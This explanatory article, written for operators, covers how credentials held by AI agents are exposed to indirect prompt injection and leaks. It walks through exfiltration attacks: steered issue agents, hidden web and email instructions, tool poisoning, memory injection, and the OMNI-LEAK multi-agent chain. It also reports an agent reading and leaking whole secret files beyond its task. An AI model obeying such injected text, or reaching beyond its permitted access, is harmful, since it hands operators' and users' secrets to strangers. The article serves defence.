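# How a secret in an AI agent's context becomes exposed to everything the agent reads

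## What it means for a secret in an agent's context to be exposed

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes text, and the software around it carries out any requests in that text to run a command, send a message or fetch a web page, then adds the results to the model's next input. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent by what it does beyond answering a single prompt: it takes in material from its surroundings, keeps state over many turns, works through multi-step plans, and changes things outside itself through tools or messages to other agents.

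Most of the things an agent could usefully change are protected, so its operator (the person or organisation that sets it up) gives it a secret, which is a value that grants access to whoever holds it. Examples include passwords, access tokens and API keys (strings by which programs identify themselves to online services). The agent also reads text written by strangers, such as emails, web pages or bug reports, because that is usually its job. A secret is *exposed* when someone able to write part of what the agent reads could cause the agent to reveal or misuse it. Exposure is a property of the setup, so a secret can be exposed for months without leaking.

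In this example, an agent answers issues for a software project, which are the bug reports and questions that people file on a code-hosting site such as GitHub. On a public project, almost anyone with an account can comment on them. The operator has put an access token for the project's repository in the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions. A second secret, the key that the model's provider uses to bill for calls, is in the process environment, a set of named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. The agent reads 40 new issue comments and 10 new web pages each day, and loads six tool descriptions on every run. It can run shell commands, post public comments and fetch web addresses.

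This set-up is ordinary. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes four classes of agent on GitHub: those that triage new issues, those that review code, those that run inside automated build-and-test workflows, and those that write changes themselves. Agents of all four classes commonly hold a GitHub token. Those inside workflows also have a shell and an environment that often contains more secrets. Anyone with a GitHub account can trigger many of these agents by opening an issue.

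### How the context is assembled

A language model works on tokens, short chunks of text that are often a word or part of one. An access token, by contrast, is a secret, and it takes up several of these text tokens when written out in a prompt. The model's *context* is all the text it receives when it produces its next output, and software assembles that text from quite different sources.

According to *Define tools*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, when a developer sends tools with a request, the API builds one system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool configuration and any system prompt the developer supplied. The published template starts with a sentence about the available tools, followed by formatting rules, the tool definitions and then the developer's own system prompt. In an agent built this way, the repository token would be a few lines below six tool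 descriptions, some of which the tools' makers may have written. Anthropic charges for the tool names, descriptions and schemas (the formal lists of a tool's inputs) as tokens in the request, along with every tool call and tool result.

The context grows as the agent works. Agents typically follow a cycle that Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, lay out as reasoning, action and observation: the model reasons about the current state, calls a tool with arguments, and receives the result, again and again until the task ends. Part-way through a morning's run, the issue-answering agent's context might hold, in this order:

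1. the tool descriptions and the system prompt, with the repository token in it;
2. the user's request to answer the new issues;
3. the model's own first output, a call to list the new comments;
4. the result of that call, which is the text of the comments, by whoever wrote them;
5. another call and its result, this time a web page that one of the comments linked to.

Before the model sees any of this, software flattens it into a single sequence. As Hofer and colleagues explain, system instructions, user requests and tool outputs are distinguished only by special markers that show where each begins and ends. Models learn to give these markers some weight, but not enough to keep the sources separate. The model then runs the whole sequence through the same attention mechanism, the calculation that lets it draw on any earlier token when it chooses the next one.

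An operating system checks permissions when a program opens a file, but no equivalent check separates the parts of an agent's context. When the agent answers a comment, a repository token in its context is as available to it as the comment is. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre by David C, a technical director there, explains that the model does not distinguish between data and instructions and only predicts the next token from the text so far.

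The order in which the agent reads things also gives little protection. An agent keeps its conversation history, so a comment it read early in a session is still in the context an hour later. The model-provider key starts outside the context, but one shell command that prints the environment would bring it in alongside the earlier comment.

### Reading the secret and writing to the reader

The person who wrote the comment cannot read the token, even though the comment and the token sit in one sequence, because that person never receives the sequence. The danger is that the comment may steer the agent, which can read the token. To *steer* an agent is to make it act on the writer's instructions instead of those of its user or operator.

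Hofer and colleagues have a notation that makes the division plain. They write the agent's context as

x = C(x_fixed, x_adv)

where x_fixed holds the system prompt, the user's request and the tool definitions, x_adv is the text the attacker controls, and C is the function that embeds the second in some document or email the agent retrieves. The attacker looks for the x_adv that maximises

P(y* | C(x_fixed, x_adv)),

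the probability that the model produces a target output y*. The repository token is in x_fixed. The author of a comment controls x_adv and nothing else.

An attacker can steal a token without knowing its value. Hofer and colleagues observe that the material an attack requires is typically already in x_fixed, and that the injected text works by getting the model to use it. For example, the injected text can tell the agent to post "the token from your configuration", and the model can copy the token from x_fixed into its output.

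The word "may" in the claim also matters, because attempts to steer an agent succeed only some of the time. Hofer and colleagues ran their attacks in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated email, banking, travel and workplace-chat tools, on 80 pairings of a legitimate task with an attacker's goal. In their most effective method, one language model drafts malicious text, another scores how far the target agent went along with it, and the first then revises the text. This succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in about 5% against GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Neither rate transfers directly to another agent with other tools, and newer models will differ. But even a 5% success rate leaves a secret poorly protected, particularly when a stranger can repeat the attack.

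*Indirect prompt injection* is the standard name for placing instructions in a source so that an agent that reads the source follows them. A source is anything whose text enters the context. The software developer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a database command (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect version. Until then, most people had assumed that only the user would prompt the model. The paper showed that an attacker with no direct interface to an application could control it remotely by planting text where the application was likely to retrieve it. It demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service, then built on GPT-4, as well as on code-completion engines and test applications made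 for the study. Data theft was among the consequences it listed.

David C gives a more everyday example. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The candidate does this without an account on the recruiter's system.

Indirect injection differs from jailbreaking because the user is more likely to be the victim than the attacker. A jailbreaker is typically a user who wants the model to produce something its makers prohibited. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss both as an embarrassment for the model vendor, even though the data that leaks belongs to the developers' own users.

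### The three conditions for theft

An author can steal a secret through an agent only if the agent can access the secret, the agent reads the author's text, and there is an outbound channel, meaning an action or output that can carry information to someone outside the system. In June 2025, Willison called a slightly broader version of these conditions the "lethal trifecta": access to private data (which includes secrets, but also an ordinary mailbox), exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally.

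A single tool can give an agent access to private data, expose it to text from strangers, and let it send data out. Willison imagines an attacker emailing someone's assistant agent and asking it to forward the owner's password-reset messages to a certain address, then delete them. The mailbox holds the private data, anyone can write to it, and the agent can send mail from it. He also cites a real case, the official GitHub server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents. The server let an agent read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private repositories, and open pull requests that exposed the private data.

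Theft requires all three conditions. If one is truly absent, the secret can't be stolen, however cleverly the attacker writes or however easily the model gives in. An engineer can verify that an agent has no network connection, but has no way to verify that its model will never follow a stranger's instruction. Willison is scornful of filtering products that advertise catching "95% of attacks", since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

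Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design rule that builds on the trifecta, works through an agent that manages a user's email. A spam message instructs the agent to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Meta describes three ways to break the attack:

- The agent processes mail only from trustworthy senders, so the malicious text never enters the context.
- The agent runs in a test environment with no real data, so the text arrives and finds nothing to take.
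- The agent can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, so whatever it gathers stays inside.

These safeguards are weaker in practice than they appear. Somebody can take over a trusted sender's account, and Meta itself warns that users may approve a confirmation box without reading it. If a safeguard removes a condition for exposure only most of the time, whether the secret leaks is again a matter of chance.

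The issue-answering agent meets all three conditions, and it has several ways to send data out. If an operator removes its ability to post comments, it can still fetch a web address that contains the repository token. If the operator also removes web fetching, the agent can still use the shell to run any program on the machine that can open a connection. Even so, repairs usually restrict outbound channels. Willison lists fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others, and reports that the vendors fixed almost all such holes promptly, mostly in this way. Willison later called the ability to send data out generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove. Such repairs leave the agent as open to steering as it was before.

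### Misuse without a way out

An agent that can still be steered and still holds its token can do harm without sending anything to anyone. *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's classic account of the problem, predates language models by decades. It describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could give the compiler the name of a file in which to write debugging output. The staff had also given it permission to write files in the system directory where it was stored, so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One user learned the file's name and supplied it as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

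The user had no authority over the billing file and never read it. He only supplied its name, and the compiler used its own authority on his behalf. This makes the compiler a *confused deputy*, a program that someone without authority induces to use its own. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's holding authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence from the staff, with no way to indicate which to use for a given file. He adds that the output code was correct when it was written and became wrong on the day the staff granted the licence. Similarly, an agent could read public comments harmlessly for a year and become unsafe when someone pastes a repository token into its system prompt.

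Suppose the issue-answering agent's operator manages to close every outside channel except the connection to the repository. If the token carries write permission, a comment can still steer the agent into deleting a branch or weakening a test. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses a case like this, in which a repository contains instructions for a coding agent to install an unapproved dependency and switch off a security test. Whoever wrote the instructions may get what he wanted even though the token never leaves the system.

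The trifecta does not cover this, as Willison acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), a few months after proposing it. He welcomed Meta's rule because it widens the third condition from communicating externally to changing state or communicating externally. The locked-down agent still fails this rule because it processes untrustworthy text, has access to a sensitive system, and can change that system.

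Taking the secret away from the model has a similar limit. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, recommend keeping credentials in separate software that makes authenticated calls on the agent's behalf. They concede that an agent holding no secret can still carry out an operation that is both authorised and destructive, and this concession carries some weight because their employer sells such software. Their arrangement does prevent longer-lived damage. A thief who copies a long-lived token can use it from his own machine until it expires or somebody revokes it, whereas an attacker who can only steer the agent is limited to what the agent can do while it is running and the steering works.

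Hardy proposed fixing his compiler by replacing file names with capabilities, objects that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. A user could then pass the compiler only permissions he already had. David C doubts that such a complete fix exists for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable" deputies, and he advises designers to assume the model will be confused and limit the damage. He is attracted to the simplicity of a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes information from that party. Under that rule, the issue-answering agent would hold no repository token while it read a stranger's comment.

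## Finding the secrets an agent can reach

Somebody has to know what an agent's privileges are before they can be dropped while it reads a stranger's text. The practical work therefore starts with an inventory of every secret the agent could reveal or misuse, where each one is, and how it would reach the model. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) reports a rule of thumb that Rich Harang of Nvidia offered at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025: "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it." The rule is slightly too narrow for an agent with tools, because the agent can fetch things that the model has not yet seen.

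### In the context, or one tool call away

The issue-answering agent has one secret of each kind. The repository token is already in its context, while the model-provider key is in the process environment, where the agent can reach it only through its tools.

The inventory has to count secrets the agent can look up as well as those already in its context, because a single tool call can bring a secret into the context. Someone who can steer the agent into posting a secret can probably also steer it into looking one up first. Agents also look up secrets with no attacker involved. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case from NordLayer, a security company, in which a quality-assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a GitLab access token in a configuration file that also contained production passwords,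 a token for an internal human-resources system and credentials for a business-intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an external AI service. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables instead. It then noted that it had leaked secrets into the session and recommended replacing them.

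This is a single case from a vendor whose own monitoring product observed it, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen. It does show why an inventory should list everything the agent can open, not only what its task needs. This task needed one token, but the assistant could open everything in the file and the environment.

Restricting one tool doesn't protect a secret that another tool can read. Microsoft (2026) found this problem in Claude Code Action, Anthropic's agent for GitHub workflows. The agent removed secrets from the environment it gave to shell commands, but its file-reading tool could still read the model-provider key from /proc/self/environ, the Linux file that holds a process's own environment. Anthropic has since blocked access to such files.

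Kenney and colleagues published a list of places to look, in the course of testing their employer's credential-handling product. From inside the sandbox where the agent's code runs, they checked:

- the names and values of the environment variables, and the process environment file;
- twelve well-known locations for credential files;
- the directories where hosting platforms usually mount secrets;
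- the metadata addresses of Amazon's and Google's clouds, from which a program can request credentials belonging to the machine it runs on.

An operator can run the same checks on any agent. He should run them from the operating-system account that the agent's tools use, since his own account may have different access. He should also record names instead of values, and run the checks outside the model, because asking the agent to list its secrets would put them all in the context. Kenney and colleagues searched partly by pattern, and they warn that this can miss credentials in unfamiliar formats.

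### Six routes into the context

To find secrets that have already entered the context, the operator needs a complete transcript, the saved record of messages, tool calls and results. Chat windows usually hide the system prompt and the tool definitions, so the transcript must include the request as the software sent it to the model. The most reliable search is for the exact values of known secrets, followed by a search for the typical shapes of keys and for words such as "password" and "token". The operator can generally tell how a value entered the context from where it first appears.

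A user may have pasted the secret into a message, often with a request such as "use this key to run the import". Kenney and colleagues treat pasting as a boundary violation and not just bad hygiene, because the chat software copies the key into systems built to retain and retrieve text. A secret can also appear in a tool result, when an agent reads a support ticket or a chat channel in which a colleague once posted a password. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, attributes about 28% of the incidents it studied to collaboration and productivity tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

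A developer may have written a secret into the system prompt or a tool's configuration. A secret in the system prompt or a tool's description appears before the first user message and is sent again with every later call. A Model Context Protocol server often needs a key to start, and that key can be in the tool's configuration file without being sent to the model. The key then won't appear in the transcript, but if the agent can open the file, it still belongs on the list as a secret the agent's tools can reach. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in the protocol's configuration files it studied. This is a vendor's count, but it is enough to justify checking these files.

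The agent may have read the secret from a file. In that case, the transcript shows a call that names the file, followed by a result with the file's contents. The NordLayer assistant's sessions would have looked like this. The whole result is worth reading, since the agent may have needed one line and received forty.

A command may have printed the secret. The value then appears in the result of a shell call, along with everything else the program wrote to standard output, the text a program normally shows on screen. The command may have had nothing to do with secrets. Programmers often have a script print its settings while they debug it, and on their own machines only they see the output. When an agent runs the script, the agent's software captures that output and adds it to the context.

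Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how common this is in *skills*, packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They randomly sampled 17,022 skills, 10% of the 170,226 on the SkillsMP marketplace in February 2026. They used keyword searches and code analysis to narrow these to 3,156 candidates, then ran each candidate with a Claude Code agent in an isolated container. The container held fake credentials, each uniquely marked so that a leak could be traced to its skill. They ran each candidate three times on its advertised task and three times with a hostile instruction planted in the content it processed. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

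They confirmed credential leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. Of these skills, 83 were malicious and 437 were merely careless. The careless ones had 1,371 issues, which fell into four types:

| Type of leak in careless skills | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials printed in logs, debugging output or responses | 1,007 (73.5%) | 352 |
| Credentials written directly into code, documentation or configuration | 249 (18.2%) | 107 |
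| Credentials passed in command arguments or web addresses | 110 (8.0%) | 77 |
| Credentials left in shell history, temporary files or caches | 5 (0.4%) | 5 |

Of the 520 skills, including the malicious ones, 394 (75.8%) leaked credentials through printed output. One skill for working with Google's office software printed both tokens that gave access to the user's account, and the agent's software put them straight into the context. In 237 of the skills, credentials leaked in at least one run with the planted instruction but in at most one of the three ordinary runs. An operator who only watches an agent do its normal work would probably miss most of these leaks.

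The 3.1% figure describes one marketplace, and the code analysis followed credentials only within single functions of Python and JavaScript programs, so it could have missed some. Chen and colleagues count a credential as leaked when it reaches any channel that the skill neither declares nor needs, and the context is such a channel. Most of their leaks are therefore secrets that entered the model's context, not thefts. For someone making an inventory, counting these exposures is more useful than counting thefts.

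An error message may have returned the secret. In that case, the transcript shows a failed tool call and a result that includes the secret in its explanation of the failure. A program that can't reach its database, for example, may print the full connection string, including the password. Some online services also take the key as part of the web address, so any error message that repeats the failed address repeats the key. Kenney and colleagues included one such service in their tests, an economic-data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They list error messages among the places where secrets get copied, but they did not measure how often this happens. This route won't show up in successful runs, so the operator has to make some calls fail on purpose, with a fake key in place of the real one.

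Lastly, the secret may have come from the agent's memory. Many agents save notes between sessions, and many replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary that the model writes. If the model copied a secret into either, the secret outlasts the message that first contained it. When a secret appears in a transcript's notes or summary and no paste, file or command in the current session accounts for it, it came from an older session. Kenney and colleagues name memory as a place where copies collect, again without measuring it. Apiiro, an application-security company, found secrets in agents' memory files and saved chat transcripts that developers had put on GitHub, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*.

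### How one secret becomes many copies

These routes can feed one another, since a key that a user pastes on Monday may be in a memory file on Tuesday. Kenney and colleagues describe the whole course of such an exposure as a chain of five stages:

1. *Introduction*: someone puts a reusable secret into a message, a prompt template, a source file, a tool definition or a server's configuration.
2. *Propagation*: the software copies it into the context, conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages.
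3. *Trigger*: something causes the agent to disclose or misuse the secret. This could be an injected instruction, a malicious tool response or an ordinary mistake by the model.
4. *Execution*: the service accepts the secret and allows whatever it permits, such as reading, writing, deleting or running up charges.
5. *Persistence*: someone reuses a long-lived secret outside the agent and the session, beyond the control of the organisation that issued it.

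For the issue-answering agent, introduction happened when the operator put the repository token in the system prompt, and propagation has happened on every run since. A stranger's comment could be the trigger at any time. The damage from the last two stages depends on the token's permissions and expiry date.

The chain is a way of ordering known weaknesses; Kenney and colleagues did not follow a real secret through all five stages. It is mainly useful here for separating the stages an operator can check today from those that depend on an attacker. The operator can find introductions and copies by searching. Kenney and colleagues also argue that the first two stages are the ones a designer can remove altogether, by using software that keeps secrets away from the model. If an agent never receives a secret, it cannot copy that secret into its logs.

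Propagation is the stage that people tend to underestimate, and in November 2026 Apiiro published a striking example of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before it runs most shell commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves a rule in a file named .claude/settings.local.json in the project's folder, and the rule may contain the exact command. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives a sample with a dummy token, shortened here:

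`Bash(curl --header "PRIVATE-TOKEN: glpat-EXAMPLEdummyTOKEN1234" ...)`

The secret is everything between PRIVATE-TOKEN and the closing quotation mark. Claude Code sets Git, the version-control program, to ignore the file, but only in the developer's personal settings on one machine. If someone clones the project to another machine, or had already added the file to the project, Git uploads the file with the rest of the code.

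Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that Apiiro searched public GitHub projects between 1 and 3 November and found 104,185 copies of the "don't ask again" file in 103,617 repositories. Apiiro counted 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, current copies of the file held 1,379 distinct secrets in 1,122 files, about 1% of the copies found. The rest came from older versions of the file, from a settings file that teams share deliberately, and from saved chat transcripts, so accounts that attribute all 2,539 to the "don't ask again" file are not quite right. The 1,379 included 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, though one organisation it notified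 confirmed that its key had been live.

Other vendors counted different things. GitGuardian searched everything developers had pushed to GitHub from January 2025 to 7 November 2026, including files they had since removed, and found 31,088 credentials in 23,276 projects. Of these, 5,343, about one in six, worked when it detected them. In April 2026 Lakera, another security company, searched about 46,500 packages of published JavaScript code. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of them included the settings file and that 33 of those files contained live credentials. All three firms sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in large numbers. But they searched separately and found the same mechanism, so it's hard to doubt that it exists, though its measured size depends on what each firm counted.

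Anthropic and GitGuardian disagree about where the exposed files came from. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said people must have created them by hand, because the program excludes the file when it creates one. According to Infobae, GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. If GitGuardian is right, each secret was once in a model's context, because the model had to write it out when it proposed the command. Approving the command then left a copy on the disk, where a later session can open it with a file-reading tool.

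Scanners find only some of these secrets. iTnews reports that of the 1,122 files, the scanner gitleaks flagged 564, its rival TruffleHog flagged 643, and neither flagged the remaining 215. Scanners look for known key formats and long random strings, but a password typed into a database command may look like an ordinary word. The operator should therefore search for exact values first. Apiiro advises keeping secrets out of commands and referring to environment variables instead. This keeps the value out of the settings file, but an agent with a shell can still print the variable.

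A secret that has reached a public place needs replacing, because deleting the copy that turns up can leave others in place. Chen and colleagues found that after developers removed credentials from their published skills, the same credentials were still in more than 50 independent copies of those projects.

### Copies held by providers and resellers

Unless the operator runs the model on his own machines, the agent's software also sends the context to an outside company at every step, and that company may keep it. More than one company may receive it, because many developers use a router, a service that passes each request to whichever provider is available or cheap, and some of those providers resell another firm's capacity.

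This exposure is separate from the one Harang's rule addresses. Someone who can read requests at a provider can take the secret from their text, without steering the agent or writing anything it reads. An agent that never followed an injected instruction would be just as exposed to this person.

HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial-security firm Dragos, tested whether this happens. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords* reports that his team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. The prompts contained canaries, which are fake secrets such as web addresses, links to private repositories and keys for Amazon's cloud. No legitimate system has any reason to use a canary, so any use shows that somebody has read it. Moore put each canary in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service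 chains*, so he could trace any canary that was used to the route it had taken. To see whether resellers were responsible, he sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and checked which routes led to canaries being used.

Canaries were triggered after being sent to at least three hosting providers that appeared to have been broken into. In the most serious case, the thieves got a couple of hundred Amazon keys. They tried some of them within hours, looked for stored files and more secrets, and added their own user accounts to keep their access. In all, they made tens of thousands of calls with the stolen keys. The provider had rejected some of the copied requests before any model processed them, so Moore concludes that they were copied where requests enter the provider's systems.

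Some resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging functions, without any break-in. Moore also recorded visits to his secret web addresses from the systems of a Chinese AI laboratory. These visits followed more than half of the requests he sent to its models from July to October, and about two-thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or for "zero data retention", a setting that is supposed to stop a provider from storing prompts. A visit is weaker evidence of harm than the use of a stolen key, but it means that the text had gone somewhere beyond the model's answer.

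Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* points out that the experiment doesn't show that providers in general leak prompts. Dividing a couple of hundred keys by two million prompts also wouldn't give a rate of theft, because the prompts carried several kinds of canary. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter, a large router, responded to the findings by removing three providers and taking 125 endpoints (the addresses at which it reaches particular models) off its list for zero data retention, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter says the breach did not involve its own systems.

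The issue-answering agent sends the repository token to the provider in every request because the token is in its context. The contents of the environment are only within reach of its tools, so the agent sends them only if something prints them.

### The inventory for the issue-answering agent

With these checks, the operator can fill in a list like the following one.

| Secret | Where it is | How it enters the context | What it allows | Copies to look for |
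|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository token | System prompt | Already there, in every request | Access to the repository, including changes if it has write permission | Requests kept by the provider or a reseller; transcripts, memory files and saved commands |
| Model-provider key | Process environment | A command that prints the environment, a script that logs its settings, or an error message | Model calls at the operator's expense | Older transcripts and logs in which something printed it |
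| Anything else the agent's account can open | Configuration files, key files, cloud metadata | A file read or a shell command | Unknown until someone lists it | Earlier versions of the project; backups |

The six tool descriptions get their own row only if a search finds a secret in them. The configuration files that start those tools belong in the third row, as does any settings file that contains approved commands. The size of that row depends mainly on where the agent runs. On a developer's laptop, it may include personal server logins and the keys to several cloud accounts, none of which the agent needs to answer a bug report. In a container that the operator rebuilds for each run, the row may be empty, but he has to run the checks inside the container to know.

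## Listing who can write what the agent reads

The inventory shows what an attacker could steal or misuse through the agent. To work out who that attacker could be, the operator has to list the agent's *authors*, the people and programs able to write or change the text it reads. Operators tend to list sources instead, such as "our website" or "the support mailbox", but a source's name usually identifies its owner, and often other people write the text. A company's website may carry customers' reviews, and a private mailbox that only one person can open can still receive text from anyone who knows the address.

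For each source, the operator can ask who can add text, who can edit existing text, and who could take over the name or address where the agent finds it. Takeovers are easy to overlook. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* describes a test by the security firm Pandex of llms.txt files, in which software publishers put set-up instructions for AI agents. Pandex found 237 references to missing, misspelled, moved or out-of-date software packages in 8,565 of these files. Strangers could register many of the abandoned names. Pandex published harmless test programs of its own, and the first agent ran one four minutes later. A stranger could therefore write software that agents were instructed to install, even though the publishers still controlled their llms.txt files.

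### Kinds of source and their authors

| Source | Who can write it | Would a person see the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a comment, review or listing there | Only the part that the browser displays |
| Page title, search result or link preview | Whoever controls the page, because other software builds these from its text and metadata | The finished title or preview, but not the fields behind it |
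| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Only the part that the mail program displays |
| Issue or comment on a public project | Almost anyone with an account | Usually, except for hidden markup |
| Shared document | Everyone with editing rights, and the authors of anything they paste in | The main text, but often not old comments or hidden passages |
| Tool description | The tool's maker, and anyone who can publish an update | Rarely, because software sends it straight to the model |
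| Saved memory | The agent, and so the authors of whatever it read earlier | Only if someone opens the memory file |
| Another agent's message | That agent, and the authors of whatever it read | Rarely |

The last column matters because a malicious instruction can reach the model without anyone seeing it, though people often assume that somebody would notice. A person sees what the browser draws, while the model receives whatever the agent's software extracts from the page. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested this with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants, only one of them in plain view. His software dropped the instruction in an HTML comment (a note in the page's code) and the one in an image's text description. The other four reached the model as ordinary page text, including one in white letters on a white background.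 Saxton tested only his own tools, and other software will keep and drop different parts.

Some agents may also receive HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of a page and browsers don't display. According to IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*, the security firm Signals Corps examined 217 million server responses and found nearly 8,000 sites sending headers addressed to AI systems. A site can also send different text to visitors that look like AI agents. Opening the page in a browser therefore doesn't reliably show what the agent received, so the operator should check the agent's transcript instead.

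An agent can read text written by a web page's owner without opening the page. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems. They found 221 in page metadata, including eight in page titles and many in the fields that messaging and social platforms use to build link previews.

An email can also contain text that the model receives but a person does not see. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (Gibney) reports a laboratory test by the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text in an email steered a summariser that had no safeguards. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) warns that an attack through the data or tools an assistant uses may work without any direct input from the user.

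Outsiders can put files even on the user's computer, because websites can save some kinds of file to the Downloads folder without a click. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that Forever Security, another security firm, found a malicious file named AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents treat files with that name as instructions. This one contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens, which keep a user logged in to a service. The firm could not establish how the file got there but suspects a compromised website.

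Tool descriptions come from whoever runs the tool, and the operator may not know who that is. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox Security, which sells software-security products, could identify a source owner for only 70% of the Model Context Protocol servers in its 2026 study. Ox also found that 67% ran on the publisher's own machines, where nobody else can verify the code. Of the servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or *tool poisoning* (malicious instructions in a tool's description).

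Memory has the longest list of possible writers, because it can preserve text from sources the agent no longer reads. Chu describes how a document retrieved in a routine web search could corrupt an agent's memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. Chu also cites an attack called MINJA, which planted entries in agents' memories using only queries and succeeded 98.2% of the time. The list for a memory file therefore includes everyone whose text the agent read while it was saving notes.

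### Following the text back

Memory and messages between agents allow *indirect influence*, which is influence through one or more intermediaries. If A can write to a document, agent B summarises the document, and agent C reads the summary, then A can influence C even though A never sends C anything and C never opens the document.

A diagram makes such chains easier to find. An arrow from X to Y means that text from X can enter Y, and a person can influence an agent if some unbroken chain of arrows leads from one to the other. To draw the diagram, the operator starts from the secret and works backwards:

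1. Write down every agent that can reach the secret, whether directly or through a tool.
2. Draw an arrow to each agent from every source it reads, including tool results, error messages and memory.
3. For each source, draw an arrow from everyone and everything that can write to it. If one of these is a program or another agent, list what it reads and continue from there.
4. If someone can choose which source the agent opens next, draw an arrow from that person too.
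5. Stop when a chain reaches a person, a group such as "anyone with an account", or text that nobody outside the organisation can change. If a chain returns to something already on the diagram, there is no need to go round again.

The diagram shows who could influence the agent, but not how likely they are to succeed. For example, an instruction may disappear when an agent summarises a document. Some arrows also limit what can be sent. If a program passes on only the number of open issues, a stranger can change the number but can't send text through it. Any arrow that can carry free text should stay on the diagram, even if a trusted colleague or a carefully written agent is at the other end.

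For the issue-answering agent, the operator would find at least these chains:

- anyone with an account → issue comment → agent
- anyone with an account → link in a comment → web page written by anyone → agent
- visitors to a website → comments on one of its pages → agent
- a tool's maker → tool description → agent
- a software package's author → output of a shell command → agent
- any of these people → the agent's own earlier reply or saved note → agent

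The list of authors has to include everyone who could have written a comment, not just the people, at most 40, who wrote a given day's 40 new ones. The ten web pages are riskier than ten picked at random, because a commenter may have supplied the link. An attacker can write a page, link to it from a comment, and wait for the agent to read it.

Accepting comments only from project members would only partly cut the first chain, because members often paste in error logs and messages from users, and the agent then reads a stranger's text under a member's name. If the operator also sets up a second agent to condense the day's comments into one digest, and the issue-answering agent reads only that, it reads one item instead of 40, but the same people can still influence it.

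### Experiments with several agents

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, February 2026) showed that a chain of this kind can get around access controls. The paper's system had an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides a request into tasks and gives them to other agents. One of those agents queried a staff database and another sent email. The database had a public table and a private one containing employees' social security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only when the user had permission, so an attacker without permission could not get the numbers by asking for them.

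The attacker instead wrote instructions in the public table, in the field for a department's name. The data then took this route:

attacker → public table → database agent → orchestrator → email agent → attacker

The attack began when a user with permission to see the private numbers asked a routine question, such as which department a colleague worked in. The database agent read the planted text, fetched the numbers, and got the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker. The access control worked correctly, because the request came from someone entitled to see the numbers, but the database agent acted as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

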